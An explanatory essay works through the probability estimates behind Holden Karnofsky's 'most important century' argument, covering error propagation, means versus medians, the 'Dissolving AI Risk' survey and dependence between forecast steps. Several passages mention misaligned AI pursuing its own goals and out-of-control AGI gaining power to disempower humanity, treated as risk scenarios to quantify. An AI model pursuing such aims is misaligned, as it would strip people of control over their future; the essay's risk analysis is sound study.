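# How errors in individual estimates affect the case that this is the most important century

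## The chain of claims behind a pivotal century

The most important century hypothesis is the claim that the twenty-first century could matter more for humanity's long-run future than any other, mainly because people may build AI systems this century that can take over the work of science. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for it in a 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes. His argument has several uncertain steps, and he gave each a rough probability. How much to trust the conclusion therefore depends on how wrong each probability could be and how a mistake in one step affects the rest.

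The idea has an older source in moral philosophy. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and he introduced the phrase that stuck in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011): "We live during the hinge of history." He had in mind the speed of scientific and technological change, and the prospect that descendants who survived the dangerous period could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union, he said that if there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, this may be the most critical period in the universe's history, since only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilization and they could still end themselves first. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) finds no argument for or against the claim in Parfit's books,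 and only a short argument in the talk, which is that humanity will be less fragile once it has settled other planets.

### Transformative AI and the two senses of the claim

Karnofsky narrowed Parfit's "next few centuries" to one century and tied the claim to one technology, transformative AI. *The Most Important Century*, the collected edition of his Cold Takes posts, defines this as AI powerful enough to bring the world into a "new, qualitatively different future". His examples of earlier changes on that scale are the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and, most recently, the Industrial Revolution.

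Karnofsky then focuses on one kind of transformative AI, which he calls PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement). PASTA is one or more AI systems that together can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He coined the name partly to avoid arguments over "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine with the full breadth of human ability. Narrower AI would be enough for his argument.

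Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, a short summary of the argument, argues that AI that could do research would be enough to cause explosive progress because it would restore a feedback loop. For most of economic history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more resources. A couple of hundred years ago population growth levelled off, and extra resources began to make people richer instead of more numerous. With AI that could do research, extra resources would buy more AI, which would produce more ideas, including ideas for making more and better AI. Karnofsky argues that systems no better than humans at building more such systems could cause explosive progress, so his case does not depend on a machine that rewrites itself into a superintelligence.

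That progress could quickly lead to a world that humans no longer run. One possibility is a world of digital people, which Karnofsky defines as conscious people made of software who could be copied or run at different speeds. Another is a world run by misaligned AI, which pursues its own objectives that are incompatible with human ones.

The claim itself comes in two strengths:

- In the first sense, technology developed this century leads to a world in which something other than present-day humans is the main force in events, and this century is the last chance to shape how that happens.
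- In the second sense, whatever replaces humans also creates highly stable civilizations that populate the whole galaxy for billions of years, so that the transition this century could shape all of that too.

The weaker version would make this the most important century for humans, and the stronger would make it the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Neither version includes a prediction about whether things will go well or badly, which Karnofsky considers very unclear.

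### The estimates and their product

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, posted on August 17, 2021, Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about 2/3 by 2100. If it is developed, he gives at least a 50% chance that digital people, misaligned AI or something else will soon afterward replace humans as the main force in the world. If that also happens, he gives at least a 50% chance that the new main force will be able to create a stable galaxy-wide civilization lasting billions of years.

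A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Take a commuter who misses her train on one day in ten, and who is late for work on nine out of ten of the days when she misses it. The probability that she is late, given a missed train, is 90%. The probability that on a given day she both misses the train and arrives late is 10% × 90%, or 9%. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and a third event adds a third factor, P(C given A and B). Karnofsky's three estimates have exactly this form, so it is legitimate to multiply them:

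| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | about 2/3 | about 67% |
| Humans soon cease to be the main force in world events (first sense) | at least 1/2 | at least 33% |
| The new main force can create a stable, galaxy-wide civilization (second sense) | at least 1/2 | at least 17% |

Taken at face value, the figures imply a one-third chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100 and a one-third chance that it arrives but humans remain the main force in events. In the remaining third, humans lose that role, and a stable galactic civilization follows in half of those cases.

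Karnofsky attaches "at least" to both conditional probabilities, which makes them minimums. If his 2/3 probability of transformative AI is held fixed, his figures imply a probability of 33% to 67% for the first sense of the claim and 17% to 67% for the second. The upper limit is 67% because each sense would be exactly as likely as transformative AI if its conditional probability were 100%. The 2/3 is itself a central guess with no "at least" attached, and a lower figure there would also reduce the 33% and 17% minimums.

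Later in the same post Karnofsky restates his position as a 15–30% chance that the label "most important century" is true "in one sense or another". In footnote 3 he refers the range back to the two conditional estimates, though neither 15% nor 30% appears there. The obvious way to get them is to multiply through and round down, which turns 17% into 15% and 33% into 30%. On that reading the lower end of the range is the estimate for the second sense and the upper end is the estimate for the first. The range is almost certainly not an ordinary margin of uncertainty around a single claim.

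The phrase "one sense or another" is also loose. Anything that satisfies the second sense also satisfies the first, so the chance of satisfying either is the chance of satisfying the first, and the range should shrink to its upper end. Rounding also puts both of Karnofsky's figures slightly below the minimums his estimates imply. None of this would trouble him much. In an appendix to the series, he gives the same estimates as at least 50% for the first sense and at least 25% for the second if something like PASTA arrives this century, and adds that he does not mean to be precise. But a reader who treats 15–30% as an error bar will wrongly think that he has already allowed for mistakes in his inputs.

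Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. For example, the coin toss before a football match is independent of the weather, because rain doesn't change the probability of heads. Multiplying conditional probabilities does not require independence, because each figure already takes the earlier steps into account. Independence is required only when the figures being multiplied ignore the earlier steps.

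Odds express a probability as the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A football team that wins three matches for every one it fails to win has odds of 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of winning. Karnofsky's 2/3 for transformative AI is odds of 2 to 1 in favour, and his floor of 17% for the second sense is odds of about 5 to 1 against. Odds are convenient because a given piece of evidence multiplies them by the same number whatever the starting point.

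Sensitivity is how much a result changes when one of its inputs changes. If a household spends half its budget on rent and 1% on coffee, its total spending is much more sensitive to rent, because a 10% rise in rent adds 5% to the total, while a 10% rise in the price of coffee adds 0.1%.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, an AI company that his wife co-founded and in which he has a large financial stake. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he still expressed a view close to the first sense of the claim, saying that humans may be about to introduce "the second advanced species ever".

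### Influentialness, and two reasons to expect a hinge

A person can accept every step of Karnofsky's chain and still deny that this is the most important century if they define "important" differently. The main alternative is MacAskill's definition, which measures a time by its influentialness, or how much expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time. Expected good is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. Under this definition, we live at the hinge of history only if we are among the most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live.

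MacAskill chose the definition to settle whether people who want to do as much good as possible should act now or invest so that somebody can act later with more money. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so waiting looks attractive unless today's opportunities are unusually good. Influentialness is meant to measure how good they are. Because the choice is between acting now and investing, the measure has to exclude investment. Otherwise earlier people would almost always count as more influential, since they could invest and pass a larger sum to whoever is best placed to use it.

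The definition also differs from the ordinary sense of importance in other ways. It concerns the good that someone *could* do, so a person can be highly influential without changing history. MacAskill's example is someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and had the chance to steer him away from politics, but did nothing. Influence also depends on knowledge. If people today have a 60% chance of choosing the right use for some money and people in the next century would have an 80% chance, then, other things equal, the money does more expected good in the next century.

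A century can be pivotal without being influential. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race, but did not know it and could not have found out. He calls such a time "pivotal" because everything afterward depended on it, but it was not influential, because nobody alive could have used resources to improve the expected future. The same could be true of the twenty-first century. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2060, humans lose control of events, and a stable civilization spreads across the galaxy with a character fixed by some technical choice that no one at the time could have recognised as decisive. All three of Karnofsky's steps would have happened, but people in 2026 would have had no more leverage over the result than the hunter-gatherer had.

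Karnofsky does consider leverage. In the summary on Cold Takes, he says that by "most important century" he means more than that significant events will happen. He also means that people alive now have the chance to affect huge numbers of future people, if they can make enough sense of the situation to find helpful actions. He calls that "a big 'if'" but gives no probability for it, so the 33% and 17% cannot be read as estimates of influentialness.

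MacAskill describes two worldviews that could lead someone to think the hinge of history is now. On the time of perils view, a term he takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom to handle that power. The period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may make it worse. It ends when people reduce the risks or settle other planets. The view requires the danger to be temporary as well as high, because humanity would have no long future to protect if the risk of extinction stayed high forever. It also requires that people can lower the risk, since otherwise the period would be only of historical interest.

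The value lock-in view holds that some technology will soon allow whoever is in charge to keep their values in force indefinitely. MacAskill associates this view mainly with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who think the technology will be AI that surpasses human intelligence. Such an AI might improve itself repeatedly over days or weeks until it could control humanity and the reachable universe. If humans managed to align it with their values, their preferences would determine the future instead of the AI's.

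Karnofsky's second sense is a version of value lock-in, reached less abruptly. On the time of perils view, this century could be pivotal even without transformative AI. MacAskill himself thinks it quite unlikely that we are at the most influential time. His reasons are that any such claim has a low starting probability and that knowledge grows over time.

### Three ways for the chain to be wrong

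The simplest mistake is a wrong number. In the same post where Karnofsky gives his own estimate of 2/3, he cites an Open Philanthropy report whose best guess for AGI by 2100 is 20%, within a range of 5% to 35%. That report's estimate is based only on how long people have been trying to build AGI, how much effort they have put in, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. Other estimates are higher. A table on Cold Takes from the same series lists about 70% by 2100 from a survey of AI researchers and about 80% from the "biological anchors" method, which estimates when it will be affordable to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks that humans do. Replacing 2/3 with 20% and leaving everything else unchanged gives 10% for the first sense and 5% for the second, while using 80% gives 40% and 20%.

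Changing one estimate and leaving everything else unchanged can introduce an error, even though each number may be defensible on its own. The 20% is for AGI, which Karnofsky notes is a stricter bar than transformative AI. His 50% for the next step is the chance that humans lose their central role given transformative AI. That chance might well be higher given full AGI, so someone who swaps in the 20% and keeps the 50% has combined two estimates that don't belong together. A mismatch can also occur when the definition stays the same, because the 50% is an average over very different worlds, such as one where transformative AI arrives in 2035 and one where it arrives in 2095.

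A missing or badly defined step is the hardest mistake to see. Several conditions in Karnofsky's definitions have no probability in his chain. The first sense requires that this century be the *last* chance to shape the transition, and no estimate covers that. If that condition had, say, an 80% chance of holding given the other steps, the 33% would fall to 27%. The claim also requires the transition to happen this century, but the estimate is for a transition "soon afterward", which could mean 2110 if the AI arrives in 2095. The second sense requires a civilization that *will* fill the galaxy, but the estimate is for one that will be *able* to, and such a civilization might never do it.

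Critics who call the whole claim too vague to test are pointing to gaps like these, and Karnofsky himself names two weak points: how complete the automation must be and whether the outcome would really lock in. He also doesn't insist on the word "most". He writes that the general idea of the series would still be importantly right if something even more remarkable happens five billion years from now.

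Including a missing piece can also raise the total. Karnofsky calls AI the most likely way for this to become the most important century, so he allows for others, and his fuller account of the first sense includes the possibility that civilization ends. The three steps do not cover a catastrophe in 2050 unrelated to AI, so its probability would have to be added to the 33%.

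## How an error in one estimate changes the final probability

Karnofsky's minimum probability for the second sense of the claim is 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or about 16.7%. Because the three estimates are multiplied, an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. For example, using 80% instead of 2/3 for transformative AI raises the result by a fifth, to 20%. Raising either of the other two estimates from 50% to 60% has the same effect.

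When estimates are multiplied together, a 20% error in any one of them changes the result by 20%, however large or small that estimate is. An error of a given number of percentage points, however, has a larger effect when the estimate is small. Raising an estimate from 10% to 20% doubles the result, while raising one from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth.

Logarithms make it easier to follow several errors at once, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log P = log a + log b + log c. With natural logarithms, multiplying an estimate by 1.2 adds 0.18 to log P, and multiplying it by 0.8 subtracts 0.22. If all three of Karnofsky's estimates should be 20% higher, they become 80%, 60% and 60%, and P is 28.8%. If all three should be 20% lower, they become 53%, 40% and 40%, and P is 8.5%. If one should be 20% higher and another 20% lower, the two corrections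 nearly cancel, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and P is 16.0%.

With the same 20% errors, each additional factor multiplies the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom by 1.5. The first sense of the claim, which has only two factors, has a range from 21% to 48%, so the top is 2.25 times the bottom. For the second sense, the top is about 3.4 times the bottom.

### Shared bias and independent errors

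When a bias causes the same log error e in every step, the total log error over n steps is n × e. Suppose a forecaster who is too impressed by recent progress in AI overstates every step by 0.3 on the log scale, a factor of about 1.35. Over three steps her errors total 0.9, and her final probability is about 2.5 times too high. Over six steps they total 1.8, and it is about six times too high.

Independent errors partly cancel, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. Statisticians usually measure the typical size of such errors by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared error. For two errors e₁ and e₂, the square of the total is e₁² + e₂² + 2e₁e₂. If the errors are independent and average zero, the last term averages zero, which leaves only the squares. So n such errors, each of typical size e, have a total of typical size e × √n.

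Three steps with an independent log error of 0.3 each have a total log error of about √(0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.52, or a factor of 1.7. Around Karnofsky's 16.7%, that gives a range of roughly 10% to 28%. A shared bias of 0.3 per step would give a range of 7% to 41%. The gap is larger with six steps, where independent errors give a factor of 2.1 and shared bias gives a factor of 6. Real chains usually fall in between, because some causes of error affect several steps and others affect only one.

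When the errors differ in size, the largest has a disproportionate effect on the total, because the formula squares each error before adding them. For example, if three steps have independent log errors of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, the total error is 0.62. Removing both small errors would only reduce it to 0.60, so a forecaster gains almost nothing by refining the two steps she already knows well.

### Estimates close to 100%

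A probability cannot exceed 100%, so upward and downward errors that look symmetrical on the log scale are not always both possible. An estimate of 90%, for example, cannot be too low by a factor of 1.35, because the correct value would be 122%. An error in the estimate for a nearly certain step can therefore make the final probability much too high, but only slightly too low. If the estimate is 95%, correcting it to 100% raises the final probability by only about 5%, while correcting it to 60% lowers the final probability by about 37%.

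The same asymmetry appears when errors are measured in odds. Suppose the correct odds for a step could be half or twice a forecaster's estimate. An estimate of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would fall to 82% or rise to 95%, which would lower the final probability by 9% or raise it by 5%. An estimate of 10% would fall to 5% or rise to 18%, which would nearly halve or double the final probability.

Karnofsky's estimates have more room to rise than most. His 2/3 could rise by at most a factor of 1.5, and each 1/2 could at most double. The final 16.7% could therefore be up to six times too low, but it could be too high by any factor.

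### Changing one estimate at a time

A common way to test a calculation is to change one input, hold the rest fixed, and see how far the answer moves. Lowering any one of Karnofsky's three estimates by 20% gives a final probability of 13.3%, and raising it by 20% gives 20%. This test makes the conclusion look steadier than it is, since changing all three by 20% in the same direction gives 8.5% or 28.8%. It also makes the three steps look equally important, because the same proportional change in any factor of a product has the same effect on the result. Finding out which step matters most requires evidence about how wrong each estimate could be.

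The effect of changing one estimate, measured in percentage points, also depends on the other estimates. If both later steps are at 50%, lowering the chance of transformative AI by 2100 from 2/3 to 20% reduces the final probability by 12 points. If both are at 90%, the same change reduces it by 38 points, from 54% to 16%. A sceptic who puts all three steps at 10% gets a final probability of 0.1%. If she then raises any one estimate to 100% and leaves the others alone, the final probability rises only to 1%, and she may conclude that nothing could change her mind. But if all three estimates are wrong together, the final probability could be anything up to 100%.

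Changing everything together can mislead in the other direction. The range from 8.5% to 28.8% assumes that all three errors point the same way, and if the errors are independent that is fairly unlikely. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 20% too low or 20% too high, so that there are eight equally likely combinations:

| Correct values, compared with Karnofsky's | Final probability | Chance of this case |
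|---|---|---|
| All three 20% higher | 28.8% | 1 in 8 |
| Two higher, one lower | 19.2% | 3 in 8 |
| One higher, two lower | 12.8% | 3 in 8 |
| All three 20% lower | 8.5% | 1 in 8 |

Three times out of four, the result lies between 12.8% and 19.2%. The average over all eight combinations is 16.7%, the same as with Karnofsky's original numbers. When uncertainties are independent, the mean of a product always equals the product of the means, so replacing single numbers with ranges around the same means does not change the average result.

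### Why the median can be far below the mean

Although the mean stays the same, the typical result can differ from it. The median, which half the results fall below and half above, is close to the mean when the errors are small, as in the table, but can be far from it when they are large.

People are often uncertain about a probability. Suppose someone trusts two weather forecasts equally, and one gives a 90% chance of rain while the other gives 10%. Her own probability of rain is the average, 50%. Now suppose an outcome requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, independently of the other. A quarter of the time both are high, and the outcome's probability is 81%. Half the time one is high and one is low, which gives 9%. A quarter of the time both are low, which gives 1%. The median of these probabilities is 9% and the mean is 25%.

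With four such steps the median drops to 0.8% and the mean to 6.25%, so the mean goes from about three times the median to about eight times. Long chains of uncertain steps produce many small results and a few large ones, and the large ones keep the mean above the median. The gap depends mostly on how uncertain the steps are. If the logarithm of the product follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, the mean is e^(s²/2) times the median, where e is about 2.718. In the earlier example s is 0.52, so the mean is only 1.14 times the median. If s is 2, the mean is 7.4 times the median, and if s is 5, it is about 270,000 times the median.

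Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed how much this can matter in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why humans had seen no sign of alien civilizations when the galaxy has so many stars around which they could have arisen. Estimates of how many civilizations there should be usually use the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of habitable planets on which life starts, and how long a detectable civilization lasts. Most people who use the equation put in a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from treating those guesses as certain.

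"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" begins with a simplified example in which nine factors, multiplied together, give the chance that a civilization arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Someone who uses the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gets a chance of one in a billion per star, and so expects 100 civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 in 10⁴⁴. The paper then reports a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each factor and multiplies them. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs. The mean number of civilizations is still 100, because the factors are independent, but half the draws give an expected number below about nine, and some give almost none.

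"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" next uses published estimates for the real Drake equation, which range from 0.0003 to 100 million detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. The paper picks one published value at random for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats this to create new combinations. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100. In 30% of the combinations the expected number was below one, so even the views of a generally optimistic field implied a substantial chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

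A single very uncertain factor can determine the result of a long calculation. When Sandberg and colleagues used their own judgement of the scientific uncertainty, the mean was 27 million and the median only 0.32. Most of the difference came from one factor, the rate at which life begins on habitable planets. They gave its logarithm a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how hard it is for chemistry to produce life. Even when they set all the other factors to the most optimistic values in the literature, there was a 41% chance that the expected number was below one.

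### "'Dissolving' AI Risk"

In 2022 Alex Bates applied the same method to AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 15% if people build AGI. The essay covers only the risk that out-of-control AGI permanently disempowers humanity, which is narrower than Karnofsky's claim that humans will stop being the main force in the world. But like Karnofsky, Bates assigns a probability to each step and multiplies them.

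Bates asked readers of online AI and forecasting forums to give a probability for each of six steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Forty-two people answered, of whom 14 called themselves experts to at least some degree. The average answers for the six steps ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product was 18.7%. When Bates asked the same people directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%.

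The self-described experts gave higher answers, with a product of 29.6%. Bates found only one step on which they differed substantially from the whole group: whether a misbehaving AGI would gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone. The experts put that at 75.9%, against 57.0% for all respondents. This difference raises the product by a factor of 1.33, out of a total factor of 1.58, which is about five-eighths of the gap on a log scale. The rest comes from much smaller differences on the other steps, mostly in the same direction.

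To see the spread of possible results, Bates separately picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. He did this 5,000 times. Slightly more than half of the products were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. From these results, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* concludes that the best single estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, and that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Bates did not consider even 1.6% negligible, and wrote that he would think hard before accepting a medical procedure with that chance of killing the patient.

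Bates's explanation is that low and high answers do not offset each other. If four random picks are each 60% and the fifth is 10%, their product is 1.3%, and even a sixth pick of 100% cannot raise it. Because no answer can exceed 100%, a single low one is enough to make the whole product low. Bates believed that people who work on AI risk had overlooked this because they expected their errors to cancel.

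The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in a different contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. Several readers replied to the announcement with objections to this essay.

### Whether the mean or the median matters

One of those readers, Ted Sanders, argued that the comparison with the Fermi paradox fails. Sanders pointed out that the expected number of civilizations and the chance of there being none can both be high. Suppose the expected number is equally likely to be 0 or 200. A calculation that uses only the average, 100, makes an empty galaxy practically impossible. But the galaxy is certain to be empty if the expected number is 0, so the true chance is about 50%. Uncertainty changes the answer here because the chance of an empty galaxy does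 not change in proportion to the expected number.

A single catastrophe is different because the quantity being estimated is already a probability. If there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 19%, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. Spreading the possible risks further apart around the same mean leaves that chance at 10%. The same applies to Karnofsky's claim, which is also about whether one thing will happen.

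About 5% of Bates's products were 50% or higher. If those products are the risks in different worlds we might live in, the most dangerous 5% of worlds alone contribute at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the total chance of catastrophe, so the total can't be 1.6%. Zach Stein-Perlman made the corresponding correction in the replies to Schukraft, saying the headline should have been the mean of the probabilities, 9.7%.

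Bates defended the focus on the spread with an example about a house. A buyer learns that her house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells her that a bad electrician wired some of the houses in the neighbourhood, and that those have a 50% chance of fire while the others have 1%. No house has a 10% risk, so the buyer should find out who did her wiring, because she might want to replace it or sell the house.

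That is good advice if she can find out before she has to act. But suppose an insurer has to set a single price for 1,000 such houses without knowing who wired which. For the average risk to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 184 of them. Around 92 of those will burn down in a year, along with about 8 of the others, making 100 fires in total. The median house has a risk of 1%, and an insurer who based the price on that would collect only enough to cover 10 fires. A decision that has to be made before the answer is known should therefore use the mean, though the spread is useful for deciding what to investigate.

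### Mixing answers from different people

The random selection also treats the steps as independent. It can combine one person's answer to the first step with another person's answer to the second, even if the first person's doubts about AI risk apply to both. Jaime Sevilla, another reader in the discussion of Schukraft's announcement, called this the core problem with the essay. He thought Bates should have calculated each person's overall probability first and then combined those.

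Mixing different forecasters' estimates can lower the average final probability. In a four-step argument, suppose one forecaster gives every step 90%, for an overall probability of 66%, and another gives every step 10%, for an overall probability of 0.01%. The average of these overall probabilities is 33%. If someone instead picks each step's estimate at random from either forecaster, the mean falls to 6.25%. Most of the resulting combinations have a high probability for some steps and a low one for others, a pattern that matches neither forecaster's view.

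In answer to a reader's question, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and averaged the results without mixing. The figures below are approximate, partly because some people had skipped questions:

| Way of averaging | Answers mixed across people | Each person's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Mixing lowered the mean by almost half. The choice of averaging method had a larger effect, changing the answer by a factor of six in one column and more than seven in the other. Without mixing, the mean of the survey's probabilities is 17.3%, slightly above the Future Fund's original 15%.

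### How the averaging method produces the headline

The geometric mean of odds combines n probabilities by converting each to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers how someone should combine the estimates of two experts, who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%, without knowing which expert to trust. The ordinary mean is 5.5%. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 30, or 3.2%.

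The geometric method gives much more weight to estimates near zero. If the first expert changes her estimate from 1% to 0.01%, the ordinary mean only falls from 5.5% to 5.0%, but the geometric mean of the odds falls from 3.2% to 0.3%. An estimate of exactly zero would make the whole average zero. Bates avoided this by changing answers of 0% to 1% and answers of 100% to 99%, but left other answers close to zero unchanged. Multiplying six answers together can also produce a very small number even when none of them is extreme.

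Sevilla nonetheless defended the geometric mean of odds as a way to combine people's forecasts, replying that it had performed best when researchers compared forecasts of complex events with what happened. He also pointed out that the ordinary mean has the opposite weakness, because one dissenter among ten experts can keep the average at or above a tenth of her own estimate, however sure the other nine are that she is wrong. He thought it safe to ignore people who answer 0%, since they are not taking the question seriously.

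The geometric mean can be reasonable when several people have all thought about the same evidence, because a low estimate may contain information that the others missed. If the numbers instead describe separate possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the laws of probability require the ordinary mean. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* has to treat its 5,000 products as something like expert opinions to get 1.6%, but as separate possibilities to get "more likely than not below 3%". For separate possibilities, the right average is the ordinary mean, 9.6%.

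Bates could have reached roughly the same 9.6% without the simulation by multiplying the mean answers for each step. He picked each step's answer independently, so the mean of the products had to come out close to the product of the means, which he later calculated as 9.74%. The earlier figure of 18.7% was higher because he had used the geometric mean of the odds for each step, and many of the answers were close to 100%, where that method gives a higher figure than the ordinary mean. Part of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the change in averaging method. Bates acknowledged the change and said he made it because other people calculated the risk that way.

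Bates regarded the choice of average as secondary and the spread of results as his main finding. But the spread measures how much 42 people disagreed, and each could give only one number per step. If all 42 had answered 50% because they thought the true figure was either 1% or 99%, the simulation would have shown no uncertainty. The spread is also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When another reader suggested removing outliers, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers for each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Low-risk results still outnumbered high-risk ones, but far fewer were extremely low.

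The median has less room to fall with Karnofsky's three estimates than in the Fermi case. Suppose the correct figure for each step is equally likely to be his estimate, half of it, or one and a half times it. The chance of transformative AI by 2100 is then 33%, 67% or 100%, and the chance of each later step is 25%, 50% or 75%. The 27 combinations give final probabilities from 2% to 56%, with a mean of 16.7% and a median of 12.5%. The median would collapse as it does in the Fermi case only if at least one step had a serious chance of being close to zero. This might be true of the last step. Suppose the probability that a stable galaxy-wide civilization is achievable is equally likely to be 99% or 1%, and nobody yet knows which. The average for that step is still 50% and the final probability is still 16.7%, but learning the answer would change the final probability to either 33% or 0.3%.

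## What changes when the steps depend on one another

"Correlation" can refer to three different problems with a chain of estimates. First, events can depend on each other, which changes the final probability. Fast progress in AI, for example, would make it more likely both that transformative AI arrives this century and that it soon displaces humans. Second, errors can depend on each other, since an author who is too optimistic about AI may overstate every step. This mainly changes how far wrong the final probability could be. Third, sources of evidence can overlap, as when two reports start from the same guess about how much computing a human brain does. The final probability then has less evidence behind it than there seems to be.

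### Events with a common cause

Karnofsky's three estimates follow the chain rule of probability, which multiplies together the chance of each step given the earlier steps. The rule holds however strongly the steps depend on one another. People make an error when they use P(B), the overall chance of B, in place of a different value for P(B given A).

Suppose that AI progress this century will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and that a chain has three steps with these chances:

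| | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Step 2 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Step 3 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All three | 57.6% | 1.6% | 29.6% |

Within each world the steps are independent, so the chance of all three is the product of the three probabilities in that world. The true probability is the average of the two products, 29.6%. Multiplying the three overall averages (65%, 50% and 50%) gives only 16.3%.

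The second calculation is too low because each step that happens makes the fast world more likely, which raises the chance of the next step. If step 1 happens, the chance of being in the fast world rises from 50% to 69%, so the chance of step 2 rises from 50% to 61.5%. If step 2 also happens, the chance of being in the fast world rises to 90%, and step 3 has a 74% chance. Multiplying the 65% chance of step 1 by 61.5% and 74% gives 29.6% again.

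Karnofsky's second and third figures are conditional, and correct conditional estimates already include the dependence between steps. So although his 2/3, 1/2 and 1/2 are close to the averages in the example, raising his 16.7% towards 30% would count the dependence twice. In the example, scaling up the correct 29.6% by the same ratio a second time would give 54%, which is impossible because the first two steps have only a 40% chance of both happening.

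Karnofsky could still have misjudged the conditional probability. His 50% would be too low if he arrived at it by picturing a typical future instead of the futures in which transformative AI had arrived. He could correct this by raising that one estimate and multiplying as before.

Using overall probabilities causes an even larger error when one step cannot happen without another. For example, transformative AI must arrive before it can displace humans. Multiplying Karnofsky's overall chances of reaching each stage (67%, 33% and 17%) gives 3.7% instead of 17%, because it counts the doubt about arrival three times and the doubt about displacement twice.

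Knowing only the overall chance of each step narrows down the chance that all of them happen very little. Three steps with chances of 65%, 50% and 50% could have any joint probability from 0%, if steps 2 and 3 never happen together, to 50%, if they always happen together and only after step 1.

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives an idea of how strong the dependence might be. It simulates when AI will automate coding and how quickly AI will improve afterward. One milestone is a superhuman coder, which can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. The simulation also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In some runs, improvements in research taste alone make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last.

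In 17% of all runs, the doublings speed up at least as much as in the same group's earlier and more aggressive forecast, *AI 2027*. Among runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, the figure is 35%. Multiplying the chance of a superhuman coder in 2027 by the overall 17% would therefore give about half the correct chance that both happen.

Part of the link comes from inputs that affect progress both before and after the superhuman coder. The rest comes from correlations the forecasters specified between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste. The published figures do not separate the two effects. The factor of two suggests that early arrival and rapid change afterward could be closely linked, but it does not apply to Karnofsky's chain, whose steps are much broader.

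Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, thought the link might be reversed, with a later arrival leading to faster change, because much more computing power would have accumulated by then. The first methods to succeed might also use that power inefficiently, leaving plenty of room for improvement. If he is right, Karnofsky's second step could be more likely after an arrival in 2080 than after one in 2030.

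### When success makes a later step harder

Rapid progress could also frighten governments into restricting AI, or lead to a war that destroys the factories that make AI chips. Either could leave humans in charge for longer than slow progress would, since people might hand over decisions to AI without much resistance if progress were slow.

Suppose step 1 still has a 90% chance in the fast world and a 40% chance in the slow one, but step 2's chances are reversed, to 20% in the fast world and 80% in the slow one. The averages are still 65% and 50%, and their product is still 32.5%, but the true chance that both steps happen falls from 40% in the original example to 25%.

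Reversing step 3 as well gives a 14.6% chance of all three steps happening, only slightly below the 16.3% from multiplying the averages. Steps 2 and 3 still tend to happen together, which offsets much of the effect of their negative dependence on step 1. A chain can therefore contain strong positive and negative dependence and still give nearly the same answer as independence would.

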